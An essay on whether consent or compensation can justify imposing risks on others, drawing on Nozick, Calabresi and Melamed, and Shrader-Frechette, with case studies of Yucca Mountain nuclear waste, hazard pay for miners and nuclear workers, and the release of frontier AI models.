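# Consent and compensation as conditions for imposing AI risk

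## What consent and compensation mean, and why AI raises the question

Driving a car puts other people in some danger, and so does selling a new drug. Philosophers call such an act a risk imposition. The person who may be harmed is the risk-bearer, even if the harm never occurs. Much of the ethics of risk concerns two conditions that might make an imposition permissible. Under a consent condition, the risk-bearer must agree beforehand. Under a compensation condition, whoever creates the risk must pay the risk-bearer, either for the exposure itself or for any injury that follows. Both conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and some researchers think that a failure could harm everyone alive.

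In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members as a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He observes that Altman, unlike the driver, had asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. It is less clear what asking them would have involved, and whether payment or a looser kind of agreement could take its place.

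### Exposure, harm and choice

In ordinary speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Risk analysts usually mean the probability of the event multiplied by its severity. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. That figure does not reflect who created the danger or whether anyone agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes risks that people take voluntarily, risks that others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks that others impose on them without it. A climber and a villager downstream of a weak dam may have the same chance of dying this year, but only the villager has a complaint against someone else.

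Being exposed to a risk also differs from being harmed. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger never learns of it and so feels no fear. Nobody has come to harm, but most people would say that the gunman wronged the stranger, that a bystander could have used force to stop him, and that a court could punish him. Some philosophers explain this by counting the risk itself as a kind of harm. Others, including Smith, look for a separate right against being put at risk.

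Ex ante compensation pays people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not harm follows, while ex post compensation pays only those who are harmed. The sleeping stranger would have a claim only to ex ante compensation.

### What counts as consent

Medicine has the most developed account of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), a patient gives fully informed consent when she is competent to decide, has received full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily.

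Courts have set different standards for what doctors must disclose: what their profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would. Understanding is often poor even after a plain explanation. Many volunteers in medical trials misread statistical statements about risk and overestimate the benefit to themselves, and ethicists disagree about whether a researcher who explained everything well may then enrol them. A threat makes consent involuntary, and an offer may do so too if it is so attractive that the person can no longer weigh the danger. This matters whenever someone proposes to pay people for their consent. Consent also requires competence, the capacity to make the decision, which an unconscious patient lacks.

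The consent requirement gives a single non-expert a veto. For example, a competent adult can refuse a transfusion that every doctor in the hospital recommends, and the doctors must respect the refusal.

The disclosure condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, even before anyone tries to contact the public. A surgeon can quote a complication rate from past operations, but Häggström points out that there is no reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe, so even a candid developer could describe the danger only as unknown and contested.

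When nobody has expressly agreed, people often appeal to weaker forms of consent. Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct. For example, a patient who does not protest as the nurse approaches with a syringe has consented, because both understand by convention what silence means. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions. A doctor who treats an unconscious accident victim relies on it, reasoning that most people would want the treatment. Collective consent comes from a vote, a government or some other representative on behalf of a group, and it binds members who object. Critics of the looser forms complain that people treat them as having the authority of express agreement, which nobody has given.

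### The problem of paralysis

An unqualified right not to be put at risk of harm would forbid almost everything, though it seems a natural addition to the right not to be harmed. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Smith gives the example of a man making toast. His toaster has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour, but the neighbour surely has no right that he refrain from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about consent. If every act that endangers others needed their actual consent, any resident could veto anyone else's driving in her town, and citizens would block one another into stalemate.

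Smith gives two reasons to doubt the obvious repair, which is to limit the right to risks above a certain threshold. First, a threshold could allow outrageous acts. Suppose it is one in 500,000. A man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The stranger's risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the act is still outrageous. Second, a threshold could allow someone to spread a large total risk thinly over many people. Dumping a toxic chemical in a pond might give one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of being poisoned, while dumping it in a river might give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two figures would rule out dumping in the pond but allow dumping in the river, even though the chance of poisoning somebody downstream is 1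 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or more than 60 percent, if the individual risks are independent.

The river example resembles many of the smaller harms people fear from AI, in which a widely used product poses a tiny risk to each of many people. Extinction is different because if one event kills everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of that event, even in a population of eight billion.

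Another solution, which Smith attributes to the philosopher David McCarthy, accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbour's right but allows good enough reasons to outweigh the infringement. But a right that gives way to somebody's wish for toast gives its holder little protection, and this solution does not explain the difference between the toaster and the 100,000 revolvers. The encyclopedia adopts a milder version, in which each person has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk but other considerations can override it. The difficulty is in stating when they do. Sven Ove Hansson's answer is that the exposure must be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the risk-bearer's advantage.

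### Nozick on crossing boundaries

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gave the choice between consent and compensation its standard form. In chapter 4, Nozick pictures a line around each person, drawn by that person's rights. Others may cross the line with that person's consent, and Nozick holds that a person may consent to anything unless he owes a third party a duty not to allow it. John Locke, from whom Nozick takes much of his framework, made an exception for killing. He held that nobody has the right to end his own life, so nobody can give that right to someone else.

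Nozick then asks why any crossing without consent should be prohibited if the person who crosses pays compensation, and why any such crossing should be permitted at all.

He defines full compensation for another's act as payment that leaves a person no worse off than she would have been with neither the act nor the payment. He measures the loss by what a reasonably prudent victim would have suffered, so that a victim cannot increase the payment by taking no precautions.

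A rule of "cross and pay" has several problems, the first of which is that it divides gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 for permission to do something to you, and you would accept as little as $20. Bargaining would settle on a price somewhere in between. Full compensation gives you only $20, and the company keeps the $80 surplus because it did not ask. A rule could instead require the company to pay the price that bargaining would have reached, which Nozick calls market compensation, but he thinks the best way to discover that price is to hold the negotiation.

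Requiring compensation also deters offenders poorly when they can escape. Let *p* be the chance of catching someone who crosses a boundary, *G* his gain, *C* the compensation he owes, *D* the personal cost to him of arrest and trial, and *E* the expense of catching and trying him, which he must also pay. Deterrence looks weak whenever *p*(*C* + *D* + *E*) is less than (1 − *p*)*G*. For example, if the chance of capture is one in five, the crossing is still worthwhile for him even when those costs total three times his gain.

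Finally, some injuries may be impossible to compensate. If nothing can leave the victim as well off as before, a rule that permits an act "provided you compensate" cannot permit that injury. Death is the clearest case, since money paid afterwards goes to someone else. Häggström's comparison also concerns death, but in that case the heirs would be dead too.

Nozick did not conclude that every risk imposed without consent is forbidden. He saw that a theory of rights must say how small a probability of harm still violates a right, but he distrusted thresholds because, in the tradition he worked in, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. With no minimum size for harms that are certain, there is no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for harms that are uncertain.

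Nozick also argued for compensating people who are prohibited from risky activities. His argument for the state concerns people who insist on enforcing their own rights, at some danger to their neighbours. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he allows the dominant protection agency to prohibit this private enforcement because it may cause conflict, or merely fear of conflict, but requires compensation for the people prohibited. By the same reasoning, a government that halted a risky technology might owe compensation to the people it stopped.

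### Property rules and liability rules

Two years before Nozick's book, the lawyers Calabresi and Melamed (1972) offered an answer to his second question in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They ask how the law protects an entitlement once it is settled who holds it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, and the holder may refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price set by a court or other public body. A consent condition on risk works like a property rule, and a compensation condition works like a liability rule. Even when the act and the sum of money are the same, the risk-bearer can refuse only under a consent condition.

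Calabresi and Melamed justify liability rules mainly by the cost of bargaining. They imagine a tract of land in 1,000 parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner, which a neighbouring town of 100,000 people would like as a park. Each citizen would pay $100, so the land is worth $10 million to the town and $8 million to its owners. A sale would benefit everyone, but it may fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. If enough of them do, the total price passes $10 million. Compulsory purchase at a publicly set price gets the park built because owners can't hold out for more.

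Accidents raise the same problem as the park, but with far more parties. If each of us held a property entitlement against accidental injury, every driver would have to find all his possible victims in advance and buy from each the right to cause injuries such as the loss of an arm or a leg. Calabresi and Melamed think this would often be too expensive and would prevent worthwhile activities. The law therefore lets people drive and makes them pay for certain injuries afterwards.

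Liability rules disadvantage people who value what they lose more than most others would. If an owner says his land is worth $12,000 to him, a public body that pays him the $10,000 his neighbours accepted cannot tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place. The same doubt arises when a court sets a price for a lost limb, because the victim can always plausibly deny that he would have sold it for that amount. People who would refuse any sum to accept a given chance of death lose the most when others may impose that risk and pay compensation.

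The lawyers' remaining category is the inalienable entitlement, which the holder may not sell. Locke's view of killing fits here, as does any view that a risk is too grave for the agreement of those who bear it to make it permissible. Consent and compensation can also be required together. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, for example, asks for free informed consent, equal protection and compensation.

### Who bears the risks of AI

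AI developers expose people to risk in different ways, and consent is more feasible for some people than for others. Users can in principle read a warning and decline the product, although accepting the terms of service is weak evidence that they understood them. Identifiable third parties, such as an employee whose manager uses an AI system to assess her, did not choose the system, but they could be asked for consent or paid if it fails. Pandemics, wars or a loss of human control that AI might bring about could affect everyone, including people who have never used a computer. Häggström concedes that individual informed consent cannot work at this scale, because giving each person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject.

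How much danger these groups face is disputed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked specialists to estimate it. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants who said they had relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions like democracy.

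On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to 12 percent when the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, but the estimate for every risk was still at least 5 percent. These figures cannot be added together because the catastrophes may well coincide.

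The experts' answers about who suffers from AI risks and who should address them bear directly on consent. The experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public at most moderate responsibility for addressing them. They assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

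Saeri and colleagues give most of the reasons to treat the percentages with caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Some 79 percent came from Europe or North America. "Catastrophic" also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, though the deaths would be far worse. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, but past research has also found that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

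Häggström puts the present risk of extinction from AI well above 10 percent, and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom he cites, would accept a risk of up to 2 percent because of the harms AI might prevent. People who agreed on the size of the risk could therefore still disagree about whether to take it. An agreement to accept the risk would also not last long, because the risk accumulates with each release. If each new model carried an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the odds of survival would drop below one half by the thirty-fifth release.

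## Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain: free informed consent and equal protection

Consent is easier to seek for nuclear waste than for frontier AI, because a government knows who lives near a proposed burial site and can ask them. The United States tried for more than two decades to bury its waste at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas, despite the state's objections.

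Most of this waste is used fuel from commercial reactors. In *Burying Uncertainty*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1993) traces the plan to 1955, when scientists advising the government recommended isolating the waste in deep rock. In 1987 Congress dropped rival sites in Texas and Washington State and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain. *Risky business*, a critique of the 1987 law, objects that Congress forced the risk on an unwilling and politically weak state. The fuel came from reactors in most of the other states, while Nevada received none of the benefits of nuclear power.

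Federal law let Nevada object to the site, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the objection. The governor objected in April 2002, and Congress overrode him in July. The 1987 law had offered a host state $10 million a year before the first waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards. To receive the money, the state had to sign an agreement giving up its right to object, which Nevada never did. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Congress offered to buy Nevada's entitlement as if under a property rule, but could also take it without making these payments.

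The project stalled anyway. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and the nuclear regulator suspended its hearings the next year. The site still has no licence and holds no waste, and most of the used fuel remains at power stations around the country.

### Which conditions of consent failed

In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues that governments and companies should obtain free informed consent from the people they propose to endanger, as doctors do from patients. She says that only the people affected have the right to consent, and that they often keep that right even when they are wrong about the danger. She wrote specifically about nuclear waste in *Burying Uncertainty* and in an article published the same year as that book, *Consent and nuclear waste disposal*.

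Informed consent to storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain requires disclosure, but Shrader-Frechette accuses managers at the Department of Energy of withholding information about the safety of the department's existing nuclear sites and punishing employees who tried to correct problems. Even full disclosure would not have been enough for informed consent, because experts could not reliably predict how buried waste would behave. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, a commercial site for less radioactive waste, officials said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to travel half an inch, but it travelled two miles in less than ten years. She admits that the geology and storage methods there differ from those at Yucca Mountain, but says that assessors used several similar methods at both sites.

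Her own forecasts need checking too. Using government estimates of past leaks, she calculates that each existing waste facility could cause about 12 cancers and 116 deaths from genetic damage per century. She then says that cancer deaths alone could reach the hundreds of thousands per site over 10,000 years, but at 12 per century the total would be 1,200.

It is harder to judge whether residents understand the risk. *Risk and Rationality* describes the people best placed to consent as well educated and able to grasp long-term and probabilistic effects. But residents who refuse a site that experts call safe may still understand it. In *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, Shrader-Frechette (1990) objects that experts often define a risk as an average annual probability of death and treat any other view as a misperception. Residents may also care whether anyone asked them and whether they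 would receive adequate compensation after an accident, and she counts these concerns as part of the risk itself. On this account, a Nevadan could fully accept the government's probabilities and still reasonably refuse the site.

Consent must also be free. Shrader-Frechette compares people who accept hazards out of economic desperation to prisoners who volunteer for dangerous medical experiments in exchange for early release. The towns most likely to accept a toxic waste dump need the jobs or the tax revenue, and their residents often know less about the danger. She argues that people able to give valid consent to a serious risk rarely give it, and she calls this wider problem the consent dilemma.

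Nevada does not fit this pattern. It had a little over two million residents in 2002, so $20 million a year came to less than $10 each. That was hardly an irresistible offer, and the state turned it down. Consent failed because Congress overrode the refusal, however one defines coercion. The competence of living Nevadans was not in doubt either, but the people who would live near the site thousands of years later could not meet any of the conditions for free informed consent.

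### Equal protection

Even if everyone in Nevada had understood the risk and a majority had agreed to it, Shrader-Frechette would ask whether the state's residents were as well protected as other Americans. Her equal protection requirement forbids leaving any group less protected from a risk than others without a reason one could offer its members.

Equal protection can require treating people differently. She compares it to the right to education, which entitles a gifted or disabled child to more than lessons suited to the average pupil. Regulators often treat a hazard as negligible if it adds less than one in a million to the average person's annual chance of death. But the same hazard may be far more dangerous to a child, an elderly person or someone who has already been exposed to other carcinogens. She cites an assessment of a waste incinerator in which the highest individual cancer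 risks varied by a factor of a thousand, and notes that people's sensitivity to toxins can differ more than 200-fold. One person could therefore bear a risk more than 100,000 times another's, which a regulator who looked only at the average would miss.

Because equal treatment is the default, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to depart from it. In her view, efficiency alone does not meet that burden, because a policy that saves money by protecting some people less uses them as a means to benefit others, unless it promotes equality in the long run. She doubts that economic growth has promoted equality.

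Shrader-Frechette's *Risk-Cost-Benefit Methodology and Equal Protection* (1986) allows unequal treatment only if it works to everyone's advantage, and if this depends on compensation, somebody must actually pay it. Economists often use a weaker test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, even if they never do. The Yucca Mountain plan would pass the weaker test if the rest of the country gained more than Nevada lost, but it would pass Shrader-Frechette's only if Nevadans also came out ahead in overall welfare, not just in money.

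### Radiation limits and future generations

The federal radiation limits for Yucca Mountain protect people differently depending on when they live. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the present limits in 2008, after a court rejected an earlier rule that stopped at 10,000 years. For the first 10,000 years after disposal, a highly exposed nearby resident may receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository. From then until one million years after disposal, the limit is 100 millirem a year. For comparison, Americans receive an average of roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

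Someone living near the site just after the 10,000-year mark could therefore lawfully receive nearly seven times the dose allowed just before it. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, as regulators usually assume, the added risk would also be nearly seven times as high.

The agency pointed out that forecasts become much less reliable over such periods, and 100 millirem matches a common international limit for members of the public. But a future resident could answer that she is no less vulnerable to radiation because the forecast is uncertain. *Risk and Rationality* predates these limits, but its argument about the burden of proof applies to them. Shrader-Frechette holds that uncertainty cannot justify unequal treatment, because nobody knows the facts that might justify it. A defender of the limits could reply that they set the maximum permitted dose and do not predict the actual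 one. If no site could prove that it met the stricter limit for a million years, the waste would have to stay above ground, where it also endangers people.

Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years and stays dangerous for more than 250,000, so the waste could harm future people whom nobody can ask for consent. Shrader-Frechette treats the lack of their consent as an ethical problem in its own right, but she does not conclude that it rules out every policy, since the waste already exists. She would keep the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century, with the agreement of the host communities, while research on burial continued. The generation that produced the waste would then carry more of the burden, and the next generation could still choose a better method.

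She gives the same reasons for protecting future people as for protecting the living. She argues that all humans have the same capacity for a happy life, and that free, informed and rational people would agree to equal treatment. The 1986 chapter adds that a government has a greater duty to reduce risks for people who have less control over their own safety. People born thousands of years after someone else created a danger have very little control over it.

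Supporters of burial also appeal to future generations, arguing that the present one should solve the problem instead of leaving its successors waste to guard. Those successors would not have consented to guard it, so the absence of consent counts against both burial and storage. The case for storage therefore has to be that it protects people better, because they can discover leaks sooner and make repairs or move the waste if they can reach it. But Shrader-Frechette reports a government warning that nobody can rely on institutions to guard the waste for more than a hundred years. Her proposal protects later generations better only if each one renews the arrangement or finds something better in time.

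### Payment alongside consent

Shrader-Frechette requires compensation both before any harm occurs, for exposure to the risk, and afterward, for the harm itself. She suggests that companies creating hazards should pay into a public fund, so that victims don't always have to sue. She would also abolish legal limits on liability, including the one for nuclear accidents.

In her account, payment accompanies consent but does not replace it. She defends paying communities by comparing them to workers in dangerous jobs, who may take a risk if they are paid and give free informed consent. She also says a community may not accept payment for less safety than federal standards guarantee, because money cannot make up for some harms. She comes closer to letting consent replace payment when no insurer would cover a risky technology. Its developers could still test it, she says, if the potential victims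 gave informed consent and signed releases, as volunteers do in medical experiments.

Elsewhere in the same book, she seems to treat consent as less absolute. She proposes giving a negative weight in cost-benefit analysis to risks that people may not have freely accepted. With any finite weight, a large enough benefit could outweigh the lack of consent. An analyst could restore the veto by assigning a value of minus infinity to a rights violation. But she leaves the choice among weighting schemes to the public or its representatives, so a majority could decide how much a minority's refusal counts, much as Congress did with Nevada's.

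The payments she has in mind can include funding for public services. She describes an agreement over a coal-fired power station in Wyoming, where the utility negotiated with residents and then paid for local roads, law enforcement, recreation and mental health services. Critics call such payments bribes, especially where people are poor. She replies that society is at fault for leaving people so desperate, and cites research that found residents care as much about independent monitoring and access to information as about money.

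*Equity and Compensation*, an introduction to five papers on hazardous technologies, describes a dispute between Howard Kunreuther and Roger Kasperson over whether payment can make up for a hazard that someone could have reduced. Kunreuther thinks compensation can substitute for reducing a risk. Kasperson thinks it cannot restore people to the condition they enjoyed before the hazard existed, and that regulators must therefore first reduce the hazard to the lowest practicable level. Shrader-Frechette's federal minimum puts her nearer to Kasperson, though his rule is stricter, because a site could meet her minimum and still be more dangerous than it need be.

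### Common benefits and the local veto

Shrader-Frechette rejects the argument that larger benefits justify exporting hazardous technology to poor countries. If larger benefits could justify any harm, she says, they could justify cruelty as long as the cruel enjoyed it enough. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that people have a right to security which society ought to defend. The same reply could also be made to a defender of Yucca Mountain who says it is fair for one place to host the waste because the whole country benefits from electricity and safe disposal.

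She also doubts that the benefits reach the people who bear the risk. Poor countries used between 50 and 70 percent of their pesticides on crops for export, although exporters defended banned pesticides as a way of feeding the hungry. Labourers were exposed to the chemicals and rarely ate the crops. Nevada's position was similar but milder, since it would have received waste from reactors that supplied electricity to other states.

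Compensation might remedy this, but the philosopher Douglas MacLean told Shrader-Frechette that compensating everyone would be practically impossible. She replied that nobody will know until governments try, and that such payments need be no more complex in principle than existing tax deductions and subsidies. She later added that a victim of racial discrimination keeps her claim to compensation even if paying it is inconvenient. This reply is stronger for a waste site than for a risk to the whole world, because a government can identify the people near the site and tax everyone else to pay them.

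The other main objection is that a local right to refuse would defeat projects that everyone needs, such as airports and waste sites. Shrader-Frechette thinks the public good can override a refusal to be vaccinated, because people who refuse may infect others, and their right to consent is limited by other people's right to bodily security. She denies that technological risks are comparable. A town that turns away a hazardous plant is usually protecting itself, and the company may have a safer way to provide the same benefit.

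This reply works less well for nuclear waste than for a new factory, because if Nevada refuses the waste, it stays near other people who may not have agreed to it either. Whether the refusal endangers them depends on how safe the alternative is. Her position therefore relies on her claim that monitored storage will be adequate for a century, and it would be weaker if that claim proved false.

It is also unclear whose refusal should count. The state opposed the project, but officials in Nye County, which contains the mountain, later supported it. The principle that only affected people may consent does not specify how close to the mountain someone must live to count as affected.

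### The release of a frontier AI model

The same requirements can be applied to a company about to release a frontier model, as OpenAI was with GPT-5. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which reports on its safety tests and safeguards. A reader can learn from the card how often the model refused dangerous requests, but not the chance of a catastrophe, for which Häggström found no reliable estimate. The developer also runs many of the tests itself and has an interest in the results, as the company operating Maxey Flats did when it told residents that the plutonium would stay put.

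Few of the people at risk could judge a long technical report of this kind, and specialists who can follow it still disagree about what the results imply. Shrader-Frechette thinks this does not entitle the specialists to decide for everyone else. A person who cannot interpret the tests may still understand that a company is risking her life, and object.

Refusing the risk from an AI model is harder than refusing the waste repository was for Nevada. A customer can decline to use the model, but she cannot stop a criminal from using it against her. Nevada had a formal right to object, and Congress had to hold a public vote to override its objection. Most people exposed to a new model have no such right, and legislatures do not ordinarily vote on whether a company may release one.

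Protection is more unequal for some harms than for others. Suppose a model makes it easier to find and exploit flaws in software. A large bank can pay specialists to repair its systems quickly, while a small hospital may depend on old equipment for years. An average risk per person would understate the danger to the hospital's patients, just as an average radiation dose understates the danger to a child. Equal protection would require the developer to judge its safeguards by what could happen to the hospital, or to help pay for the hospital's defences.

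Releasing an AI system that risked human extinction would expose people to that risk equally, but it would still violate the requirement of consent on the largest possible scale. The developer could pay people only before any extinction, perhaps with a share of its profits. By Shrader-Frechette's standard, the payment could not replace their consent or justify a lower level of safety.

Shrader-Frechette's argument about future people applies only partly to AI. People in the distant future would exist to suffer the harm from a leaking repository, but if AI killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and a duty to protect future people equally does not obviously cover that loss. The argument applies more directly to dangers that survivors would inherit. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that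 determine how the model behaves), other people can keep copies indefinitely. Her reasons for keeping waste retrievable are also reasons to keep a model withdrawable while its dangers remain uncertain, although withdrawal would not undo harm already done.

Developers might reply that refusing AI also endangers people, as refusing a vaccine does, because new models could help cure diseases. Shrader-Frechette holds that people are generally more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. By that standard, a company that creates a new danger is more responsible than a public that forgoes a possible cure. Someone who rejects this distinction will find the vaccine comparison more persuasive. Even so, equal protection would require the cures to reach the people whom the models' release leaves less protected.

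## Hazard pay for miners and nuclear workers: compensation in advance

Shrader-Frechette compares payments to communities with hazard pay, the most familiar kind of compensation in advance. Hazard pay seems to satisfy both the consent and compensation conditions, since a roofer can turn the job down and is paid whether or not he falls. But Shrader-Frechette doubts that many workers in such jobs have really consented, and economists disagree about whether they are paid extra for the risk at all.

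### From Adam Smith to a price for risk

Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that people weigh the advantages of a job against its disadvantages. If two jobs require the same skill and are otherwise alike, but one is more dangerous, nobody will take the dangerous one until the employer pays more or offers something else in return. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. In theory, it also gives employers a reason to improve safety, because a safer firm can attract workers at a lower wage. Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Workplace Pollution*, points out that the theory assumes workers know the hazards they face and have other worthwhile jobs to choose from.

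Since the 1970s a group of economists led by W. Kip Viscusi has tried to measure the differential. They combine surveys of workers' pay with records of deaths on the job, and estimate an equation of this form:

ln *w* = *α* + *βX* + *γr* + *ε*

Here *w* is a worker's wage, *r* is the yearly risk of a fatal accident in the worker's line of work, and *X* is other characteristics that affect pay, such as age, education and experience. The constant *α* sets the starting level, and *ε* covers whatever the other terms leave out. The key coefficient, *γ*, gives the approximate proportional rise in pay for each added unit of risk among otherwise similar workers.

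Peter Dorman and Les Boden, who reviewed this research for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, give a simple example. Suppose workers earn $50,000 on average, and an added one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death raises their pay by 2 percent, or $1,000. Dividing the premium by the added risk gives the value of a statistical life:

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

Each year, a group of 10,000 such workers would collect an extra $10 million in total, and on average one of them would die. The $10 million is the total that many people accept for taking a small risk each, not an amount for which any one of them has agreed to die.

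*The Military VSL* (Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi, 2024) pooled 1,025 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 labour-market studies and arrived at a preferred average of $11.8 million in 2021 dollars. American agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figures can also be used to calculate pay for dangerous work. *Why troops in combat jobs should get higher danger pay than others*, in Military Times, uses a value of $13 million to arrive at average danger pay of $1,056 a month, which corresponds to an added risk of death of roughly one in 1,000 per year.

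### The consent dilemma in the coalfields

In chapter 5 of *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette argues that only someone who understands the long-term danger and does not desperately need the money could validly consent to a dangerous job. Such people usually find safer work. Those who take dangerous jobs tend to be poor or to have little schooling, and she doubts that they are free and informed enough for their agreement to count. This problem, the consent dilemma, also arises when a poor town accepts a waste dump.

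Her main example is coal mining in Appalachia. Corporations based elsewhere controlled the jobs there, along with 80 percent of the land and mineral rights. The region had few other industries and offered no training for other kinds of work. She calls this a monopsony, a market with a single dominant buyer, in this case of labour. A miner could take a dangerous job, go without work or leave home. She argues that his choice would not be wholly voluntary even if the pay were generous and he knew every risk.

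Defenders of hazard pay can explain part of this pattern by the fact that people buy more safety as they grow richer, so a wealthy person may turn down a mining job at a wage that a poorer person freely accepts. The fact that rich people avoid the mines therefore does not prove that the miners lacked a choice. The shortage of other employers is better evidence of a lack of choice, because Adam Smith's theory requires that workers be able to go elsewhere. A company that faces no competition for workers has little reason to pay them extra for danger.

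Shrader-Frechette says that society must either give up the traditional requirement of free informed consent or pay more to people who would otherwise be unlikely to agree. But a larger payment is harder for a desperate person to refuse. Higher pay would leave a desperate miner better off without giving him another job to choose, and closing the mines would remove the best of his few options. Her argument is more persuasive as a case for safer mines and other local employers than for either of the remedies she names.

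### The nuclear weapons workers

Economists who defend hazard pay accept that workers must know the risks, and many propose better education as a safeguard against exploitation. In *Workplace Pollution*, Shrader-Frechette examines this idea using the case of the 600,000 people who had worked in the US government's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. She says one would expect these workers to be unusually well treated, because they worked for one of the richest governments in the world or for its contractors.

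The limits she cites allow a member of the public to receive 100 millirem of radiation a year. A nuclear worker may receive an average of 2,000 millirem a year over five years, and up to 5,000 in any one of those years, which is fifty times the public limit. Her equal protection requirement would oblige policymakers to justify this gap, and they defend it partly by arguing that workers receive higher pay for the exposure.

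Before 1990 the ratio of the workers' limit to the public limit was ten to one, and she concludes that protection for workers has been getting worse. But the ratio would have widened in the same way if regulators had cut the public limit from 500 to 100 millirem and left the workers' limit alone. In that case protection for workers would have worsened only relative to the public, because their own limit would not have changed.

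Her evidence about what the workers knew is more damaging. At the Mound plant in Ohio, a contractor sent people to clean up radioactive material without telling them which isotopes they were likely to encounter, and it left their test samples unanalysed from 1991 to 1994. When it did analyse them, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, a radioactive metal. The contractor then withheld the results from the Department of Energy for nine months. The department later penalised it $112,000 for problems that had lasted about five years.

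Other records were little better. Operators at the Fernald plant said their radiation monitors could be wrong by 100 percent in either direction. Congressional investigators found that contractors had applied "correction factors" that turned some workers' recorded doses negative. The department admitted that it had often entered a missing dose as zero. Officials also acknowledged that workers who reported safety problems had faced threats to their jobs and security clearances.

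Shrader-Frechette does not report what these workers earned, so we cannot tell from her study whether they received hazard pay. Even if they did, it could hardly have been an agreed price for their exposure, because often neither they nor their employers knew the dose. In 2000 Congress created a programme to compensate those who had become ill, which it would have had less reason to do if hazard pay had already settled their claims.

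### Whether the premium exists

In a blog post about Dorman and Boden's review, *Risk without reward*, the statistician Andrew Gelman observes that the most dangerous jobs pay very little and that highly paid jobs are usually safe. This does not refute the theory that workers earn extra for accepting danger, because the theory is about workers who could do the same jobs. It predicts that a roofer earns more than he would on the ground, not that he earns more than a lawyer. Researchers disagree about which differences between workers and between employers they have to adjust for.

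Dorman and Boden use a 2013 study by Viscusi as their benchmark. Viscusi estimated the value of a statistical life at $9.9 million, using data on more than 126,000 workers. He assigned each worker the average fatality rate for their industry and occupation. With 50 industries and 10 occupations, about 250 workers shared each rate, although some of them must have had much safer jobs than others.

Viscusi also counted only fatal injuries. According to the Economic Policy Institute review, occupational diseases kill five to 13 times as many Americans as injuries do, and nobody knows which jobs account for most of these deaths. If diseases killed ten times as many people as injuries, and in the same jobs, the wage premium would cover roughly ten times as much risk, and the value of a statistical life would fall to about a tenth of the published estimate. If the diseases instead struck mostly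 in jobs with few accidents, Viscusi could have counted the most dangerous jobs as safe.

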